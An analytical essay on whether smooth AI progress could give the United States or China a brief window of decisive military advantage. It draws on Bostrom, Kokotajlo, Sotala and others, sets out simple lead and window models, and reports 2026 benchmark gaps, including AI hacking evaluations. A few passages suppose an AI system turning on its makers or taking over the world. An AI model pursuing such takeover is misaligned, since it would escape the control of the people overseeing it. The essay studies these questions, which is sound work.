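# Transient windows of decisive advantage within continuous AI progress

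## What is a transient window of decisive advantage?

A transient window of decisive advantage is a limited period in which one state has an edge that a rival can neither match nor defend against. In the best-known example, from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, while the Soviet Union had no comparable force. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on the history of the idea, both governments knew this would not last because a Soviet weapons programme was already under way with help from spies. Several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for preventive war, which means attacking a rival now so that it cannot become stronger later. President Eisenhower balked at the likely death toll. The window closed as the Soviet Union acquired bombers and eventually intercontinental missiles.

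AI might open a similar window between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, but it is not obvious that it could. Unlike the atomic bomb, which arrived suddenly, AI improves a little with each new system, and the state in second place may be only months behind.

### Domination and lesser kinds of advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strongest form of superiority, a decisive strategic advantage, in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than any human. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes a definition of it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least equals the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. According to *Superintelligence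 7* (2014), Katja Grace's summary for a reading group, it could if its lead over the next project became big enough. The winner might then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, one decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination.

Bostrom's definition sets no minimum duration, so a few weeks of superiority would qualify if that were long enough to take over. Some later writers add permanence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), for example, includes the ability to hold the position indefinitely, and describes the technical possibility of reaching it as deeply uncertain. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* instead requires the ability and the plausible political will to stop every other actor from developing stronger technology. The United States of 1950 arguably didn't qualify because it lacked the will. Superiority also depends on the opposition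 at the time, so a leader can lose its advantage without losing any capability. Pablo points out in *Decisive strategic advantage* that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

An advantage can also be much smaller. A state might, for example, find a way to blind a rival's air-defence radars for a week. That could win it a crisis over a disputed island, but the rival would still have its army and nuclear weapons afterwards. The power to do enormous harm does not amount to domination either. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) uses "major strategic advantage" for a level of superiority that is only enough to threaten society with catastrophe. Sotala was writing about an AI system that turns on its makers, but the distinction also applies to states, since a government able to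 kill hundreds of millions of people may still be unable to rule the survivors.

In the windows that matter most for two great powers, one state for a time has the ability to defeat or disarm a particular rival. This is a larger advantage than in the case of the blinded radar, but it falls short of world domination. Even with hindsight, it is hard to say which past cases qualify. Readers who discussed Grace's summary disagreed about whether the atomic monopoly did. One noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled it.

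### Smooth progress, fast progress and the size of a lead

Progress is continuous when it comes without large sudden jumps, and discontinuous when a new system lands far above the previous trend. Neither word describes speed. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains that speed is about how quickly AI becomes superintelligent, while continuity is about how surprising each step is. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares fast, continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point on it is much higher than its immediate neighbours. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress is very fast but requires no jump. AI goes from 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

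Speed changes what a lead is worth. Call the state that is ahead the leader, and the state closest behind it the follower. The clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are at a given moment. Suppose the follower stays exactly six months behind. If AI improves by two levels a year on some imaginary scale, the leader is one level up. If progress accelerates to twenty levels a year, the same six months put the leader ten levels up. Roughly:

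capability gap ≈ clock-time lead × rate of progress

There is no agreed scale of this kind, so the formula is only an aid to reasoning. It does explain Bostrom's claim, as Grace summarizes it, that a project which starts accelerating just behind the front-runner may still be far inferior when the front-runner reaches superintelligence.

A window closes when the follower catches up or when defenders have hardened their systems, whichever comes first. Adaptation time is how long defenders need to harden their systems once a new offensive capability exists. Conversion time is how long the leader needs to turn that capability into an operation it can rely on. If the lead is six months, adaptation takes four and conversion takes three, all counted from the day the leader gains the capability, then the window closes after four months and the leader has one month to act. If conversion takes five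 months, even a leader with excellent models has no time to act.

Adaptation times vary widely. Engineers can sometimes repair a software flaw within days. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the much slower example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, whose construction formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The class is meant to serve until late in the century.

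### Why many expect rivals to stay balanced

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputes the common view that AI will grow the way industry did in the Industrial Revolution, across many projects, with innovations spreading through trade and theft. In his paraphrase of that view, somebody will always be only slightly behind the front-runner, and coalitions will make up the difference.

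Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, put numbers to a version of this in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. New technologies usually diffuse because their owners gain more by selling them widely than by hoarding them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. This is a strong argument against a small company taking over the world, but a much weaker one against a large state doing so, because the state starts with far more resources. A country that already produced a quarter of world output would need only a threefold rise to equal everyone else combined, and might need less to overpower a single rival.

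Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI progress is continuous, there may be no level of AI that beats every lower level, including the one just below it, though people who want to race seem to imagine one. Level 30 might dominate level 15 but not level 29. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, goes further, asserting that AI has "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage".

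That assertion is too strong, because "AI capability" averages many skills, and an average does not decide a war. A threshold is a level of capability at which something strategically important first becomes possible, and a state can cross one while its general lead stays modest. Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff* (2016) that a relatively small edge in one crucial skill may be enough where attack is easier than defense, and that ordinary economic growth has often given one attacker a temporary advantage. OpenAI lists "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics" among AI's effects on international security.

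Three candidates come up most often, and Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, find all of them in the writings of people who expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate the rest:

- **Automated AI research.** AI systems do the work of improving AI with little or no human labour, which could let the leader pull away.
- **Cyber offense against critical systems.** AI finds and exploits flaws in the software behind power grids or military command sooner than defenders can repair them.
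- **Disarming a nuclear rival.** AI helps a state find, destroy or intercept nearly all the weapons with which its rival could retaliate.

The first of these may be near. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about it. According to a summary by IFP, an American think tank, the letter says the companies are close to fully automating AI research and development.

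### Second strikes, and whether attack beats defense

Nuclear states deter one another through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. When both sides have it, neither gains by striking first. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, this deterrence requires that the victim's leaders be able and willing to order retaliation, that enough of their weapons survive, and that the damage matter to the attacker. An attacker could therefore try to kill the leadership, destroy the weapons, or shelter behind missile defenses. If a new technology removes none of these conditions, a nuclear-armed rival can still deter its use.

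Steady improvement in a capability can hide a threshold in its strategic effect. Suppose a state keeps ten missile submarines at sea, and an enemy has the same independent chance of finding each. If that chance is 80%, the chance of finding all ten is about 11%. It rises to 35% if the chance of finding each is 90%, and to 90% if the chance is 99%. Sensors that improved a little every year would therefore give the enemy no usable first strike for a long time, and then something close to one fairly quickly.

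Even a probability close to one may not be enough. At 99%, the attacker still has a one-in-ten risk that at least one submarine escapes. In a summary of an interview for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Luisa Rodriguez describes even a 95% effective first strike as a massive gamble. Against 600 warheads, such a strike would leave 30. Experts also disagree about whether AI could achieve such reliability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites writers who fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

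The same contest between measure and countermeasure exists in every field, and analysts call its state at a given time the offense-defense balance. A small lead can be dangerous if a new technology helps attackers more than defenders, but even a large lead may not create a window of decisive advantage if the technology helps defenders more. Sotala takes two reasons to worry from the security expert Bruce Schneier: attackers adopt new tools sooner, and they need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time. But Schneier also observes that society mostly wins anyway, because attackers have so far been unable to do enough damage to bring it down.

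### Is a lead of months worth anything?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a short lead in AI could be decisive in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He draws on the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent researchers could compress decades of military development into a few years, so that a lead of one to three years would give an advantage as large as the coalition's. If there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI in an accelerating loop, he thinks "mere months could be decisive", because they could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The leader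 might then shut down a rival's military by hacking, before building much new hardware of its own.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the milder claim in 2026 that a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous" to the United States and its allies. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, because it sells frontier models and was arguing for measures that would hold back its Chinese competitors.

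In the Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson reply that the competition has no finish line and offers "only minimal rewards for temporarily gaining the lead". Their main evidence is that AI knowledge spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about its methods, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Rivals also copy by distillation, training their own models on the outputs of better ones. Arbel and Tokson admit that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making equipment have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and tacit skill, which are harder to copy than an algorithm.

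The Gulf War is weak support for Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of months in AI could become a military lead of decades. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had already built, tested and fielded its equipment. An AI leader would first need an intelligence explosion and then a great deal of engineering, and Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow the process.

The evidence for the other side is also incomplete, because DeepSeek's four months show only how long a lead may last, not what a leader could do in that time if progress were ten times as fast. Arbel and Tokson say that the only lasting way to win would be to use a temporary advantage to disable the competitor for good, by conquest, destruction or the threat of annihilation. They call that a catastrophe and a moral abomination, and they doubt that even radically advanced AI could neutralise a nuclear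 deterrent. So "minimal rewards" describes a leader that goes on competing peacefully. They expect self-improving AI to meet diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the bottlenecks, and they think a follower would soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. That may well be right, but a window could still open between the time the leader's systems begin to improve themselves and the time the follower's do.

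## How can smooth progress give one side a sudden edge?

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that smooth progress could give one side a decisive edge if it was fast enough. He later found a serious mistake in the argument, which is easy to repeat because "being ahead" can mean two different things.

### A thirty-year lead in a faster age

Kokotajlo started from a slogan he had heard from Christiano, that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He then asked how far ahead of everyone else a country would have needed to be to take over the world in the era when the Industrial Revolution began. His answer was about 30 years. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought a single ship of a new type could have beaten all the older ones combined. In a dogfight between two air forces 30 years apart, the newer one would be limited only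 by its ammunition.

He put this on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point advantage means about a 90% chance of winning. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. But no country ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries. A few powers always stayed near the frontier and kept one another in check.

The next step is a division:

lead needed ≈ 30 years ÷ speed-up

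If a decisive advantage takes a lead of 30 years at the old pace, a 3-year lead is enough when progress is ten times as fast. When progress is a hundred times as fast, 0.3 years is enough, or a little under four months. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology.

Kokotajlo's argument also requires that a project can keep such a lead. In his simple model, each project discovers innovations at its own rate, publishes some and hoards the rest. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the biggest private hoard is ahead, even if all the others together innovate faster. He expected leaks and spying to be only a little more frequent than today, because humans would still be doing them. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that fast, smooth progress would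 let a single project or AI system dominate the world.

Kokotajlo's argument also had a weakness in its numbers, separate from the main problem he later found. He imagined a lead that narrows to six months and equated it with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. On his assumptions, six months would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial era.

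One reader disputed the historical premise, arguing that Germany in 1939 depended on the trade of its time, including Soviet goods that Tsarist Russia could not have supplied. The reader said Germany began the war without enough fuel and munitions in reserve to conquer Western Europe, and the industry of 1910 could not have made up the shortfall. On this view, German tanks would have won every battle until they ran out of petrol. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have taken Western Europe first and then used its industry. The reader also cited Afghanistan, where the United States had close to the same 30-year advantage in weapons and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo accepted that example but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

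Another reader pointed out that a company 30 years ahead differs from a country 30 years ahead, because an aircraft maker sent back three decades would lack the materials and parts that other firms supply. This objection matters a great deal for AI, since a state could have software far ahead of its factories.

### Ideas and months

A few months later, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time, and the two are interchangeable only while the pace of innovation stays the same.

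Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower finds 100 a year. The leader is then three years ahead. If everyone starts to innovate ten times as fast, the follower finds 1,000 ideas a year and needs only 0.3 years to find those 300. To stay three years ahead, the leader would now need 3,000 ideas that the follower lacks.

| Pace of innovation | Lead needed, on Kokotajlo's assumption | What 300 hoarded ideas are worth |
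|---|---|---|
| Industrial era | 30 years | 3 years |
| 10 times as fast | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| 100 times as fast | 0.3 years | about 11 days |

In every row, the leader has a tenth of the lead it needs. Acceleration shrinks the required lead, but it shrinks the lead that a fixed hoard provides by the same factor, so acceleration alone doesn't help the leader.

Kokotajlo explained the difference with two identical cars accelerating one after the other up a motorway ramp. The distance between them grows, but if the first car entered three seconds ahead, it is still three seconds ahead at the top. In this case, which is favourable to the leader, both sides hoard everything, the leader's larger stock of ideas makes it faster, and its hoard grows in step with the general pace of progress.

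In the less favourable case, only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own researchers, and the other 90% are public discoveries that anyone can use. In an invented example, the leader starts 300 ideas ahead and gains 1,000 a year, 900 of them public, while the follower gains the same 900 and finds 90 of its own. After a year the leader is 310 ideas ahead, but the follower, gaining 990 a year, can cover that distance in under four months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead under these conditions would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

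He still thought that the lead needed for domination shrinks as progress speeds up, and that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably have a large enough lead. But he could no longer conclude that a normal lead would be decisive just because progress would be fast. His argument now depends mostly on the share of progress that the leader makes in private.

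Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds the same effect in a model of two countries that pause their AI development. Both freeze their capabilities, so the gap between them stays fixed, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the trailing country secretly broke the agreement at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later, it would need 5.7 months. The inputs are illustrative, but the catch-up time shrinks by the same logic as in the table.

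Gan also separates two meanings of "six months behind". The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. These can differ by a factor of two, because a follower that mostly copies runs short of things to copy as it gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

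where δ is the fraction of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own progress at the moment the leader stops. For a calendar lag of six months to mean a catch-up time of 12, u has to be about 3.9, so that copying accounts for roughly 80% of the follower's progress. By contrast, a follower that copies nothing but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months in Gan's model, although it too starts six months behind.

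The 12-month figure applies only if the leader halts. If the leader keeps advancing and its ideas keep spreading, the follower will reach the leader's old level sooner. In either case, the lag between the release dates of comparable models is only a rough guide to how long a window would stay open.

### Companies, states and copying

Christiano had never accepted the hoarding model. He argued that projects pay for access to one another's private innovations, so a project that refuses to sell ends up with less money and less technology. He also thought AI progress came mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, which makes it harder for a small group with secret insights to get far ahead of everyone else.

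But he conceded that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war handily, and he expected this to happen over ever shorter periods if economic and technological progress accelerate. His objection about money also applies less to a state because, as Kokotajlo pointed out, a government could tax an economy that is booming thanks to publicly available AI and spend the revenue on a project that publishes nothing.

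It is unclear whether copying would speed up along with invention. In a discussion of Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025), Kokotajlo argued that people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed, so if the leader were progressing at 100 times the normal pace, whatever rivals learned would be obsolete by the time they could use it. Davidson saw no reason for copying to accelerate less than inventing, since copiers start with clues and would also have very capable AI.

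Part of the disagreement was resolved when it became clear that Kokotajlo was picturing superhuman AI competing against unaided humans. He accepted that a follower whose AI was six months behind but still superhuman would copy at somewhere between 1 and 100 times human speed. Davidson's picture seems more relevant to rivals as close as the United States and China, but the follower still might not keep up, because the AI it used for copying would be worse than the leader's.

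### What a constant six months would be worth

Suppose the leader does keep the same clock-time lead while progress accelerates, like the first car on the ramp. If capability doubles at regular intervals, the ratio between the two sides is

ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the mostly software tasks that AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a six-month lead contains 1.67 doublings, so the leader's systems can complete tasks 3.2 times as long as the follower's can. If task length doubled every month, the same lead would contain six doublings and the ratio would be 64. A tenfold advantage requires a lead of 12 months at the slower rate but only a little over three at the faster one.

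A constant lead in time can also produce a widening gap in capability in a model with no fixed doubling time. Gan's model measures capability on a scale from 0 (AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, and the second half of the scale takes only about three of them. By Gan's equation for the leader, a follower that stayed exactly six months behind would trail by 0.1 in month 6, 0.2 in month 12 and 0.7 in month 18. Most of the gap opens in the last six months, even though capability rises without a jump.

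The 64 is doubtful as a measure of capability, and more so as a measure of military superiority. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale for AI on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. If capability were proportional to the length of task a model can complete, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than everything before it. A ratio of 3.2 means that if the follower's systems can manage ten-hour tasks, the leader's can manage 32-hour ones. That difference might be decisive if some crucial military task takes a skilled person 20 hours, but irrelevant if there is no such task.

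In chess, which Lewis also discusses, a program can dominate much weaker opponents but not a near-equal. The best programs never lose to humans, but from the normal starting position a slightly better program would draw endlessly against a slightly worse one, so organisers have to set up unbalanced positions to tell them apart.

Wars also depend on more than how much better one side's software is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, based on evidence from earlier general-purpose technologies. On this view, strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. A state with AI 64 times as capable by some measure may have better drone designs, but it still has to manufacture the drones, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly.

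### A narrow edge

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff*, Sotala asks which skills an AI would have to master to gain such an advantage, and how well compared with humans. People who worry about a hard takeoff, a very quick rise to superhuman intelligence, can skip this question by assuming the resulting AI would be better at everything. Sotala's answer is that the AI's offensive ability in some field must exceed the defenders' ability in the same field. In his example, an AI that outmatches humanity's defenses against biological attack needs only moderate skill in logistics and production to take advantage of the collapse. Whether intelligence hits diminishing returns above the human level may therefore not matter.

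Smooth progress can give one side a sudden edge because its offensive skill need only pass the other side's defenses by a small margin. Sotala adds in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that how good an attacker must be depends on how good the defenders are. A window therefore depends on the gap between the leader's offense and the rival's defense, which may have little to do with the gap between their best models.

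Sotala's case weakens when the attacker is a state rather than an AI. He notes that nations generally avoid engineered pandemics because the disease could easily spread back to them, whereas an AI without a body might not care. A state also gains little from wrecking an economy it depends on, unless it can confine the damage to resources that only its opponent needs. A government that wants to disarm a rival without mass deaths or a collapse of world trade therefore needs a far more precise capability, and a larger edge, than one that only wants to destroy.

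### How long could a leader use its edge?

A simple threshold model with hypothetical numbers illustrates how clock-time lead, adaptation time and conversion time relate to one another. All three are measured from the day the leader's new offensive capability first works against the rival's current defenses.

usable window = the shorter of clock-time lead and adaptation time, minus conversion time (and never less than zero)

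If the lead is 6 months, the adaptation time 9 months and the conversion time 4 months, the leader has 2 months to act. If the conversion time is 8 months instead, the leader has no time to act.

Gan uses a formula of the same form for the opposite problem, in which a country has paused and discovers that its rival has not. The time available to that country is the rival's catch-up time minus the country's own delay in restarting, again with a minimum of zero.

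The shorter of the first two times determines when the window closes. In the example, cutting adaptation time from 9 months to 7 doesn't shorten the window, because the follower would have closed it by then anyway. Cutting it to 5 leaves the leader with a window of one month. Similarly, a longer lead helps the leader only until it reaches 9 months, because the defenders will have adapted by then.

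Averages are misleading because the usable window can be zero. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be 3 months or 9 months, with the other numbers as before. The average lead is still 6 months, but the usable window is either zero or 5 months.

In practice, the periods in the formula would not all start on the same day. If the leader kept its capability secret, defenders might lose months before they began to adapt. The leader could also shorten conversion by starting to prepare an operation before its AI was good enough. The formula also uses a strict rule that ends the window as soon as the follower has the capability, even though the follower needs time for conversion too. If that also took 4 months, the follower could not strike until month 10, after defenders had finished adapting. The leader could then act without fear of a reply in kind from month 4 to month 9, which is 5 months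 rather than 2. The strict rule makes sense if the follower can use its new capability immediately for something other than attack, such as finding and repairing the same flaws.

It also matters how the window closes. If the follower closes it by matching the leader, both sides may be able to do the same damage, and neither can prevent it. The American atomic monopoly ended this way when the Soviet Union built its own force, which left both countries' cities vulnerable. If defenders close the window by hardening their systems, the attack stops working for everyone, including the follower when it catches up. In the first worked example, parity arrives in month 6 and defense in month 9, so for three months both sides have the capability and neither can defend against it. If hardening took ten years, that shared exposure would last for most of a decade.

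A leader would not know any of these numbers with confidence, since two of the three depend on what its rival is doing in secret. The reader who doubted Kokotajlo's example of German tanks predicted that, if progress is gradual, several advanced AI systems would have windows of decisive advantage at different times and let them pass, because none could be certain enough to act. A government could likewise let a usable two-month window pass because it could not tell that it had one.

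## How far ahead is the leading side today?

In the second half of 2026, the best publicly available Chinese AI models were roughly two to seven months behind the best American ones, depending on the skill tested and the date the tester counted from. Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. This comparison roughly approximates the gap between the two countries because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

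### General ability

The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score and find the first day a public closed model matched it. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

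When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by one day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot was already offering the model in its own apps in late October, and measured to that date, the lag was under eight weeks. Published figures disagree partly because of this choice of date.

The research group Epoch AI has its own general index. The group's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI also put the May gap at 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

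Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models using METR's data on the length of task that a model can complete. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, found that open models lagged by about 4.4 months and calculated that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. That ratio assumes that task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. If it doubled every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November, the same lag would give a ratio of 2.3.

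These figures may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. Rankings also depend on the index used. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, at its launch, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index. In the same week, Astra was tied for first on Epoch AI's index.

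### Hacking ability

The lag is usually longer in hacking. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI measures the lag with 70 short tasks and with simulated networks that models must break into. One of these networks, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

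The same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They gave Kimi K3 and American models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked each model to turn them into working attacks. The most capable American models gained full control, meaning they could run any code on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though on a network with no active defenders.

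The two institutes called these results preliminary. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is very uncertain because it rests on a single benchmark, and they did not convert it into months. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations interpreted the assessment as a lag of about six months. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release.

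Epoch AI's most recent estimate, published in October, is that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimate concerns GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a hacking index, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August, when the same score would have meant a lag of four to five months.

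| Open-weight model | Ability | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months at release |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months at release |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking index (Mantell and Stewart) | between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months in October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index (Raschka) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
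| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated networks (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)) | Claude Mythos 5 | about 4–5 months at release |

Even within hacking, the lead depends on the task. GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

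For the threshold model, the relevant lead is in the particular capability a state wants to use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Five months later, another Anthropic publication, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reported that similarly capable models "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 still scored 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so it may not have caught up completely, but five months is a fair first estimate of how long an important lead in hacking lasted.

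### Unreleased models

All these tests compare models that the public can use. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

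If each side keeps its best models private for some time before releasing them, then roughly:

real lead = gap between releases + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Suppose an American company releases a model three months before a Chinese company releases a comparable one. If the American company held its model for five months before release and the Chinese company held its model for one, the real lead is seven months. If the American company had waited three months longer, both models would have come out at the same time, but the real lead would still be seven months. The public gap could therefore narrow just because American companies have slowed their releases. Axios reported in August that some had done so over security risks.

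Chinese companies may also hold things back. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes that they seem to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models proprietary. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but first limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The released version still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, so Moonshot could probably have produced a model better at hacking than the one AISI tested.

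The gap between open and closed models also exists within the United States, so it does not by itself show that one country is behind another. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Direct estimates of the gap between the countries rest more on judgement. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Sullivan gave no method but credited the lead largely to better access to advanced chips. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". In July, McGuire had estimated the lead at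 six to eight months.

### Computing power

A state whose models are no better than its rivals' could still run many more copies of them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. With equally good models, a country with seven times the computing power could run seven times as many copies, or run each copy on a problem for seven times as long.

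China's real share is hard to establish. Sullivan said that China makes only about 4% as many chips as the American company Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40%. A count of the chips inside China leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia.

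Cheaper models can make up for some of the shortage. AISI compared the cost of short hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved. At the developers' advertised prices, a task cost about $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If prices reflected the hardware needed, a country using the cheaper model could do about 45 times as much of this work per chip. But prices also include profit margins and subsidies, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did much worse on the simulated networks. McGuire notes that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, costs more to use than some versions of the American flagships and has to run on advanced chips, almost all of them made by American firms.

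### Could the lead widen or vanish?

Anthropic built its two scenarios for 2028 on this difference in computing power. In the first, the American government stops chip smuggling, closes off foreign data centres and curbs distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. Anthropic reasons that more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, which make the chips more productive.

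In the second scenario, the government leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls. Chinese models stay only a few months behind, and China gains the advantage by deploying them faster in its economy and armed forces. The United States still has better models, but that no longer helps it much.

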